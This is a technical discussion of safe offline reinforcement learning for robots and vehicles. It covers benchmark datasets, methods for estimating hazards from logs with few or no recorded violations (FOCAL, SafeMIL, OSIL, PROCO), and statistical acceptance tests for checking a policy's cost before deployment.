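Much of the experimental work on safe offline learning uses a public benchmark called Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL). As Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, describe it, the datasets contain both safe and unsafe trajectories, with a wide range of returns and costs. They come from three simulators:

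- **Safety-Gymnasium** has navigation tasks, where a robot must avoid hazards, and velocity tasks, where a robot earns reward for moving forward but incurs a cost above a speed limit.
- **Bullet-Safety-Gym** has balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots that run or circle and incur a cost for leaving a safe region. Some of the running tasks also have a speed limit.
- **MetaDrive** has nine driving tasks, which combine three levels of road difficulty with three levels of traffic.

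Researchers usually divide a policy's average cost per episode by a cost limit and call the policy safe if the result is at most 1. With the limit of 10 used for Safety-Gymnasium, a "safe" robot may break the speed limit in an average of ten steps per episode. Costs below are divided by the limit in this way unless stated otherwise.

Keswani and colleagues introduce an algorithm called FOCAL, which estimates how close each state is to an unavoidable violation. It gives a state a score h(s) of −1 if the state has no cost and 25 if it does. The hazard value of an action is then

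Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max(h(s), V_h(s′)),

where V_h(s′) approximates the lowest hazard value among the logged actions in the next state. The maximum keeps a future violation from averaging out against the safe steps before it. A state counts as infeasible if V_h is above 0.

If a violation is k steps away whatever the agent does, this recursion gives a value of at least −1 + 26γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, this bound is positive for k up to 324. If violations scored 1 instead of 25, it would be positive only for k up to 68, so the larger score lets the learner recognise danger much earlier.

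In states it classifies as feasible, FOCAL trains the policy to earn more reward. In infeasible states, it trains the policy to reduce the hazard value. In both cases, a penalty keeps the actions close to the logged ones. When the policy runs, it generates 16 candidate actions, discards those with a positive hazard value and takes the most rewarding of the rest. If it discards all 16, it takes the one with the lowest hazard value.

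To see what happens when a batch holds less danger, Keswani and colleagues kept only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest total cost and trained FOCAL again. They did this for three velocity tasks, with three training runs each:

| Robot | Trajectories kept | Average recorded cost (limit 10) | Return, full data | Return, reduced data | Policy cost, reduced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 449 | 10.46 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
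| Hopper | 448 | 18.87 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Half-cheetah | 499 | 10.79 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The policies stayed within the cost limit of 10 on every task in this test, but the batches still contained many violations. Even the safest fifth had an average cost above the limit. Multiplying average cost by the number of trajectories gives totals of about 4,700, 8,500 and 5,400, so there were still thousands of bad steps for fitting the hazard estimate. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the test reduces the danger in the data without eliminating it. A stricter version was impractical because fewer than 3% of the trajectories in these datasets had no cost.

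The lower returns could come from the smaller size of the reduced batches or from their trajectories, which are probably slower because speed incurs the cost. For the half-cheetah, a random quarter of the full data gave a return of 0.90, so size alone mattered little there. Keswani and colleagues didn't run that comparison for the ant or the hopper.

The hazard estimate can also be wrong when all the data is available. In three Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, FOCAL had classified the action as feasible in between 12.5% and 25.7% of the steps that preceded or contained a violation. The average cost still stayed within the limit.

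### A few labelled bad trajectories

Some logs have no cost column, but someone can still identify a few trajectories that went badly. For example, a fleet may have some accident reports and many more ordinary drives that nobody has assessed. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns from 50 labelled bad trajectories and 200 unlabelled ones, with all rewards and costs removed.

A bad trajectory may contain only a few bad moments, but its label applies to the whole trajectory. SafeMIL therefore compares a group of K bad trajectories with a group of K unlabelled ones. A neural network assigns a cost between 0 and 1 to every state-action pair, and training pushes the average total cost of the bad group above that of the unlabelled group. To do this, the network has to assign higher costs to behaviour that is more common among the bad trajectories.

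The comparison is informative only if the unlabelled group includes some good behaviour. If a fraction α of the unlabelled trajectories is good, the probability of drawing at least one is

1 − (1 − α)ᴷ.

With α = 0.1, this is 57% for groups of 8 and almost 100% for groups of 128. In a test with a swimming robot, larger groups led to safer policies, up to a point.

SafeMIL then imitates the unlabelled trajectories, weighting each one exponentially less as its estimated cost rises. It was safer than the methods it was compared with on three velocity tasks and one navigation task. On two other navigation tasks it was competitive, though on one of these an older method based on ranking trajectories kept costs lower. Burnwal and colleagues report that SafeMIL's safety results were a median 3.7 times better than the best baseline's.

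Their test makes the separation fairly easy because they built the unlabelled set only from trajectories in the highest and lowest quarters of total cost. Real drivers are rarely all reckless or all careful. A follow-up, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), therefore allows the unlabelled trajectories to have any cost, although it still assumes high returns.

OSIL also learns a cost from comparisons between bad and unlabelled trajectories. It then estimates the long-run cost of each action and looks for the policy that best imitates the unlabelled data while keeping its estimated long-run cost within a limit. This should help with infeasible states, because an action that looks harmless now gets a high estimated cost if costly behaviour tends to follow. Burnwal and colleagues report a nearly 2.8-fold improvement over the best baseline across velocity and navigation tasks.

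Both methods learn whatever features distinguish the bad trajectories, and those features may not be what made them bad. If every recorded accident happened at night, the network could assign a high cost to darkness. The learned cost also has no natural unit. A limit of 0.01 on it doesn't mean one crash per hundred trips, so the designer still needs other evidence to set a budget.

### No violations: safe labels on infeasible states

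Staying close to the data fails if the log includes states that were safe only because somebody intervened, even when every recorded step is safe.

Suppose a delivery robot approaches the edge of a loading dock at 1 metre per second and can slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second, so it needs half a metre to stop. A supervisor presses a remote cut-off, which has a much stronger brake, whenever the robot comes within 0.3 metres of the edge. The log contains hundreds of approaches to that point and no falls. But a robot that started braking on its own from there would still be moving at about 0.63 metres per second when it reached the edge. If a policy that copies the log perfectly were deployed without a supervisor, the robot would drive to within 0.3 metres of the edge and then fall off.

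The hazard recursion can't detect this. If no recorded state has a cost, h is −1 everywhere, so the only consistent hazard value is also −1 everywhere. The state at 0.3 metres gets the same value as one in the middle of the yard. Pessimism, as in the survival-instinct result, helps only if the learner detects that no recorded behaviour continues safely from the edge.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, propose supplying the missing danger from a verbal description of the safety rule. Their method, PROCO, works as follows:

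1. Train seven models on the log to predict the next state, and keep the five that predict held-out data best.
2. Give a language model a description of the robot's sensors and the safety rule. Ask it for a short program that marks states as safe or unsafe and is somewhat stricter than the rule.
3. Check the program against 100 recorded unsafe transitions, all of which it must mark as unsafe, and against the safe log, of which it must mark between 10% and 30%. If it fails, report the figures to the language model and ask again, up to ten times.
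4. Use the program to relabel the log.
5. Start from logged states and simulate one step of the current policy, with some random noise added to its actions. Treat the result as unsafe if any of the five models predicts a state that the program marks. Keep only the simulations that contain a violation.
6. Estimate hazard values from the relabelled log and the simulated violations, using the worst of the five predictions for each simulated step.
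7. Train the policy on the logged actions and rewards, using these hazard values in an existing algorithm.

In one task, the rule prohibited coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar. The language model's first program used thresholds of 0.3 metres for hazards and 0.45 metres for pillars, and marked only 2% of the safe log. After feedback, the model raised the thresholds to 0.6 and 0.75 metres, and the program marked 40%. The third version used 0.45 and 0.6 metres, and the share it marked was within the required range.

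In a walking task, the check revealed that the robot's observation can miss speed violations in the middle of a step because it contains the speed only at the end. A 5% margin below the limit caught 98 of the 100 unsafe transitions and a 10% margin caught 99, so the language model chose 15%.

The strict program matters because the models' predictions get worse the further ahead they go. A model using steps of a tenth of a second must predict four steps correctly to show that the robot at 0.3 metres will fall. If the program already marks everything within 0.3 metres of the edge as unsafe, one step is enough to identify the states just outside. Across all tasks, the average cost was 0.60 when simulating one step, 0.87 with two steps and 4.41 with five. Longer simulations hurt results mostly in navigation tasks, where the models were less accurate.

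### What PROCO's results measure

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 12 navigation tasks and five velocity tasks, using DSRL data from which they had removed every unsafe transition. They combined it with three existing algorithms, called LSPC, CAPS and FISOR. FISOR is the source of FOCAL's hazard recursion. The 100 unsafe transitions per task served only to check the program, so the same results cover both a training set without violations and a small set of known violations. Removing the checks gives the closest thing to a test with no recorded violations at all:

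| Learner | Average return | Average cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the safe data | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO, program unchecked | 0.15 | 1.45 | 8 of 17 |

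A policy that imitated only safe behaviour exceeded the limit on all 17 tasks, with an average cost more than four times the permitted level. Deleting the violations apparently left much of the behaviour leading up to them in the batch, as a supervisor's interventions would. The unchecked version still reduced FISOR's cost by 86%, but it stayed within the limit on only about half of the tasks. A hundred known violations, which might come from old accident reports, are evidently very useful even when the learner never trains on them.

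Xue and colleagues report safety improvements of "over 400%" without defining the percentage. The published figures match the fall in average cost multiplied by 100, so 100% means a reduction equal to the whole cost limit. For CAPS, the cost fell from 4.96 to 0.69, a difference of 4.27, which the paper reports as 427%. The relative reductions, which cannot exceed 100%, were 79% for LSPC, 86% for CAPS and 94% for FISOR.

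The safer policies earned much less reward. FISOR's average return fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and it was about zero in the two tasks where a car has to press buttons. Some of these policies are probably safe because they do very little.

According to a theorem in the paper, adding PROCO cannot make a policy less safe through underestimated hazard values, but the policy can still become less safe for other reasons. For the walking robot, PROCO raised the safety cost of LSPC from 0.00 to 2.08 and that of CAPS from 0.39 to 2.83.

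PROCO also depends on someone who knows the danger and can describe it. If the rule covers the edge of the dock but not the ice on the ramp, the program will mark icy states as safe, and the simulations won't contain any slips. The sensors must register the danger too, and the current version can't work from camera images. Xue and colleagues note that a human expert could write the program instead of the language model, which seems quite feasible with only a few distances or speeds to set.

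### Whether FOCAL and PROCO disagree

FOCAL learned safe policies from batches with little danger in them, whereas algorithms much like it failed in PROCO's tests. The difference lies in how little danger there was. Both papers report costs for the same three velocity tasks on the same scale, and Xue and colleagues also tested FISOR with a tenth of the benchmark's unsafe data, using three random selections:

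| Violations in the training data | Learner | Ant | Hopper | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | FISOR | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Those in the lowest-cost fifth of trajectories | FOCAL | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A random tenth | FISOR | 0.94 to 1.62 | 1.51 to 3.21 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| None | FISOR | 10.47 | 3.23 | 16.13 |
| None, with simulated violations | FISOR with PROCO | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

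The comparison is rough because FISOR's settings differed between the papers and FOCAL trains its policy differently, but the results don't conflict. FOCAL's test shows that a hazard estimate can still work after a large reduction in recorded violations, while PROCO's shows that it fails when none are left. Nobody has published a test of FOCAL on a log without violations, but because it uses the same recursion as FISOR, it would be unable to distinguish an infeasible state from a safe one.

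Both tests concern missing danger, so they don't bear on the corridor experiment of Carrara and colleagues, where the safe route was missing.

FOCAL's result may not extend to other kinds of task. With a random tenth of the violations, FISOR was safe on the half-cheetah and nearly safe on the ant, perhaps because a speed limit is a single threshold on a quantity the robot can largely observe. With the same proportion, FISOR's cost was 15 to 21 times the limit on tasks where a car has to press buttons among obstacles. Its cost averaged about 7 times the limit over all 17 tasks, compared with about 0.75 times when PROCO was added on the same data. Simulated violations therefore look like the better choice for a navigation task with few recorded ones, although FISOR's average return was only 0.14 with PROCO, compared with about 0.44 without it.

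## Checking the batch and the policy before deployment

Any learner may produce wrong cost estimates for a policy, so someone should check for errors before the policy runs unsupervised. The first checks need only the log, while later ones need test runs, preferably in a simulator or under supervision.

### Counting visits and violations by region

Suppose two logs each hold 1,000 episodes and 25 crashes, and the candidate policy would take the safe corridor on 80% of its trips:

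| Region | Log A: visits | Log A: crashes | Log B: visits | Log B: crashes | Policy's visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe corridor | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Risky corridor | 500 | 25 | 500 | 25 | 20% |
| Turned back at the entrance | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0% |

Both logs have an average crash rate of 2.5%, but log B contains nothing about the corridor that the policy would use most.

Another useful check is to group episodes by total cost and compare the average reward in each group. If the low-cost episodes earned almost nothing, the log may lack a safe way of doing the task. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) saw a similar pattern in trained policies. The two authors could bring the worst episodes within budget in tasks where safe episodes were frequent and well rewarded, but not where safe episodes were rare or earned little. Applying their finding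 to a batch is an extrapolation.

A designer can fill in the last column by running the policy in a model fitted to the log and noting where it first leaves well-covered states, since the model's predictions are unreliable beyond that point. The coverage ratio doesn't help much here because one missing state-action pair makes it infinite. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) instead uses the probability that an episode enters any poorly covered pair. If this probability is 2% and an episode costs at most 1, those episodes add at most 0.02 to the expected cost, a bound that is still twice a budget of 0.01. The paper doesn't claim that every finite log is enough to estimate this probability.

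When a log has no cost column, someone has to label episodes. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use 200 yes-or-no labels, each recording whether an episode exceeded its budget. A model trained on comparisons between short clips ranks all the trajectories by safety, and a statistical test checks, at 90% confidence, whether at most 25% of the top-ranked group are unsafe. If that group contains 30 labelled trajectories, it passes only if at most four of them are unsafe. The procedure certified a selection on four of fifteen benchmark tasks and did not certify one on the other eleven. The certificate covers the training data, not the policy, and a log with no record of danger would pass easily.

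### Estimating the policy's cost from the log

The next check, off-policy evaluation, estimates the safety cost the policy would incur if it ran. It can use importance weighting, the correction for oversampled gusts described earlier. Each logged episode gets a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the logging policy.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 logged episodes enter a region that the new policy always enters. Each of those 50 episodes has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and the other 950 have a weight of zero. The effective sample size, in the form that *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses as a check before release, is

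(Σw)² / Σw² = (50 × 20)² / (50 × 20²) = 50.

The log therefore provides about as much evidence as 50 episodes of the new policy. Each crash among them adds 20/1,000 = 0.02 to the estimated crash rate, so the estimate can't fall between 0 and 0.02. The estimate therefore can't show whether the policy meets a budget of 0.01.

Longer episodes make this worse because the weights multiply from step to step (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*). If the new policy always takes an action that the logging policy takes half the time, a ten-step episode that matches the new policy has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a log of 1,000 episodes contains about one such episode. Weighting single transitions by visit frequency avoids this multiplication, but *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) notes that the estimate is still imprecise when the new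 policy often visits state-action pairs that the logging policy rarely visited.

The effective sample can be a tiny fraction of the data, as in two recent medical studies. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, evaluated a policy on 500 patients and reported an effective sample of 1.9, with one patient carrying about two thirds of the total weight. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an effective sample of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients in a stroke registry. That is 0.21%, below the common rule of thumb of at least 10%.

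Fitted Q evaluation learns the policy's long-run cost with the same kind of recursion that trains a value function. It needs no weights, but its errors are harder to detect. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward estimate only has to rank actions correctly, whereas underestimating the cost can make a policy unsafe. The paper therefore trains several cost networks and compares an upper estimate with the budget. A designer can also compare fitted Q evaluation with a weighted estimate. In the stroke study, the two differed by 0.055 under one definition of the reward, well above the permitted 0.02, and by 0.007 under a definition that adjusted for confounding. Agreement between the two methods is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because both use the same log.

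### A missing region can make the cost look low

Thomas and colleagues prove that a weighted estimate of the return is too low on average when the new policy takes actions that the log cannot contain. Such an underestimate is conservative for a reward but dangerous for a safety cost. For example, if the log covers only the safe corridor and the policy always takes the risky one, every weight is zero, so the estimated cost is also zero.

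The average weight should be close to 1, so an average of 0 here is a warning. Many methods rescale the weights to average 1, which removes this warning.

A more robust remedy is to scale the episode's total cost C to between 0 and 1 and estimate 1 − C instead. Behaviour missing from the batch then makes the policy look less safe. In the example, the estimate of 1 − C is 0, so the cost could be as high as 1.

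This protection can require far more data, as a result by Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, shows. They ask how many logged requests an operator needs to certify that a rule for choosing among five language models rarely exceeds a cost budget. The following log sizes give a 90% chance of certifying one of 32 candidate rules at 95% confidence, using weighted counts of the overruns:

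| Requests that must stay within budget | Log chooses models uniformly at random | Half of choices random | A fifth of choices random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,800 | 4,400 |
| 95% | 1,900 | 3,600 | 8,600 |
| 99% | 8,600 | 16,700 | 50,300 |

With uniform logging, counting overruns took 1,900 requests at the 95% level. Counting the requests that stayed within budget, which is equivalent to using 1 − C, took 26,700, and 300,000 were not enough at the 99% level. Overruns are rare, so a few of them carry most of the information about which model is at fault. It therefore seems sensible to count overruns where the first check found good coverage, and to use 1 − C where it did not.

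These figures are for single decisions, and sequences of decisions are harder to evaluate. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) studies logging policies that react to earlier events, as a human supervisor would. In its test problem, the error depended mainly on the expected number of informative episodes, which can be a tiny part of the log. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) is more encouraging. It claims that its method can estimate the whole distribution of returns from as much data as other methods need for the average.

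### Acceptance tests on logged data

Under an acceptance test, the designer deploys the policy only if an upper limit on its cost, at a chosen confidence level, is within the budget.

Thomas and colleagues developed such a test for rewards, using a lower limit. A few weighted returns can be enormous, which makes this limit hard to compute usefully. In a simulation of a weak car climbing a hill, the largest weighted return in 100,000 trajectories was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. Their method uses 5% of the data to choose a cap, lowers any larger values in the other 95% to that cap, and computes the limit from that 95%. The average weighted return was 0.191, and the 95% lower limit was 0.154. A standard bound that depends on the largest possible value gave a lower limit of −5,831,000, although no return could be negative.

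Capping can only lower the average, so capping costs directly could hide a rare crash with a large weight. Applying the test to 1 − C also solves this problem.

The test needs a lot of data when the policies perform similarly. In a simulated advertising task, the old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. The test needed two million trajectories to set a lower limit of 0.077 on the new policy's rate, just enough to show an improvement.

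Later methods extend the idea to other kinds of undesirable behaviour, following the general framework in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* by Thomas, da Silva and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The algorithm uses one part of the data to select a candidate policy and a separate part to calculate an upper limit on the policy's unsafe behaviour. If the limit is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The check uses separate data because a learner tends to select policies whose costs happen to look low in its own data.

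Testing many candidates on the same data brings this bias back. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, repeats such a test to improve a policy in stages. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) states that the error probability over k rounds is at most kδ, where δ is the error probability of one test. With δ = 0.05 and 20 rounds, this bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. The simplest remedy is to divide δ by the number of tests planned.

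### About 300 clean test episodes

If the designer can run the policy itself, no weights are necessary. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, describe an acceptance test for policies whose inner workings the buyer can't inspect. After N independent episodes without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at confidence 1 − δ is

1 − δ^(1/N).

With δ = 0.05, this first falls below 1% at N = 299, matching the missed-event formula. So claiming less than 1% violations at 95% confidence takes about 300 test episodes with no violations. In the earlier example, 5% of logged episodes enter the region, so demonstrating the same claim from the log would take about 6,000 episodes.

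A good policy can fail this test by bad luck. Allowing a few violations in a longer test makes that less likely without weakening the claim:

| Violations allowed | Episodes required | Chance that a policy with a true rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

The tester must choose a row before starting, because moving to the next row after a violation gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass. Testing several candidate policies also increases the chance that an unsafe one passes. If 20 policies each take a zero-violation test, each needs 597 episodes without a violation to keep the overall error at 5%.

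The zero-violation test lets the tester stop at the first violation, because the policy has already failed. A policy that crashes in 5% of episodes would fail after about 20 episodes on average, having crashed only once. Where even one crash is unacceptable, the tester should use a simulator or have a supervisor intervene before a crash, counting each intervention as a violation. GS and colleagues also count an unfinished task as a failure, so a policy can't pass by stopping early.

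A policy can also meet its budget on average and still have some episodes with very high costs, a problem that CVaR detects. Tetteh and Fleming found that navigation policies trained with CPO, a standard algorithm, had an average cost of 19 against a budget of 25, but their worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. *BCPPO* (2026) found that 18 of 175 trained policies met the budget on average but not in the tail. The acceptance test should therefore use the same measure of risk as the safety requirement. If the requirement limits how often episodes may exceed a budget, *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) recommends estimating the probability of exceeding it from the distribution of whole-episode costs, because that probability can't be computed as a sum over stages.

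### The budget sweep

If a policy takes its cost budget as an input, the tester can also request a range of budgets and plot the achieved cost against the requested budget. Points on or below the diagonal are within budget.

The achieved costs must come from test runs or a separate evaluation. If they come from the learner's own cost estimates, the plot only shows that the learner believes it is obeying the budget. Those estimates are still worth recording next to the achieved costs, as the two-corridor example shows:

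| What the learner got from its batch | Achieved cost at β = 0.01 | At β = 0.03 | At β = 0.06 | Learner's own estimate at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good data on both corridors | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| No data on the safe corridor | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Half the true crash rate | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| No record of danger | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

(The last row assumes that the learner extrapolates and expects a high reward in the risky corridor.)

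If the policy performs poorly only at low budgets, this suggests that the batch lacks a safe alternative. The corridor experiment by Carrara and colleagues fits this reading, since the policy trained on the reward-seeking batch did badly where it needed the safe corridor. If the policy's safety costs exceed every requested budget, this suggests that the learner underestimates those costs.

Both readings are inferences and can be wrong. The second and fourth rows have the same achieved costs, so only the learner's own estimates distinguish them. In the 2019 driving task, the policy exceeded a budget of zero because it underestimated the cost, not because a safe route was missing. The range of budgets also matters, because if the sweep stopped at 0.04, a missing safe corridor would put the cost above every budget too.

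Haroon and Fleming's results suggest that unsafe training data can also make a policy exceed its cost budget. CDT, an algorithm that takes a cost target as an input, exceeded the budget on eight navigation tasks even when they lowered the target to a fifth of the budget. It stayed within the budget when they trained it on a certified selection of safer trajectories. The original data may have contained so much unsafe behaviour that the target had little influence. Lowering the target is therefore not a dependable way to keep a policy within its budget.

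A sweep also needs enough episodes at each budget. With 300 episodes per budget, costs of 0.01 and 0.02 correspond to about three and six crashes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Deciding what to do

When more than one row applies, the designer should follow the strictest.

| Result of the checks | Probable cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The policy relies on a region with few or no visits in the log | Its cost there is unknown | Collect more data there, or restrict the policy to covered regions if the log is closed |
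| Achieved cost and the learner's estimate both exceed low budgets | The safe alternative is missing | Collect more careful behaviour, and don't offer those budgets until then |
| Achieved cost is well above the learner's estimate | The learner underestimates danger | Train more cautiously, then test again with new episodes |
| The policy passes only at some budgets or in some conditions | The data support part of the intended use | Restrict the policy to that part, counting every budget and condition as a separate test |
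| There were no violations, but the upper limit is above the budget | Too few test episodes | Do not deploy yet, and plan a larger test |
| The upper limit stays above the budget after retraining, or nobody can test the policy without risking serious harm | Nobody has shown that the policy is safe enough | Do not deploy |
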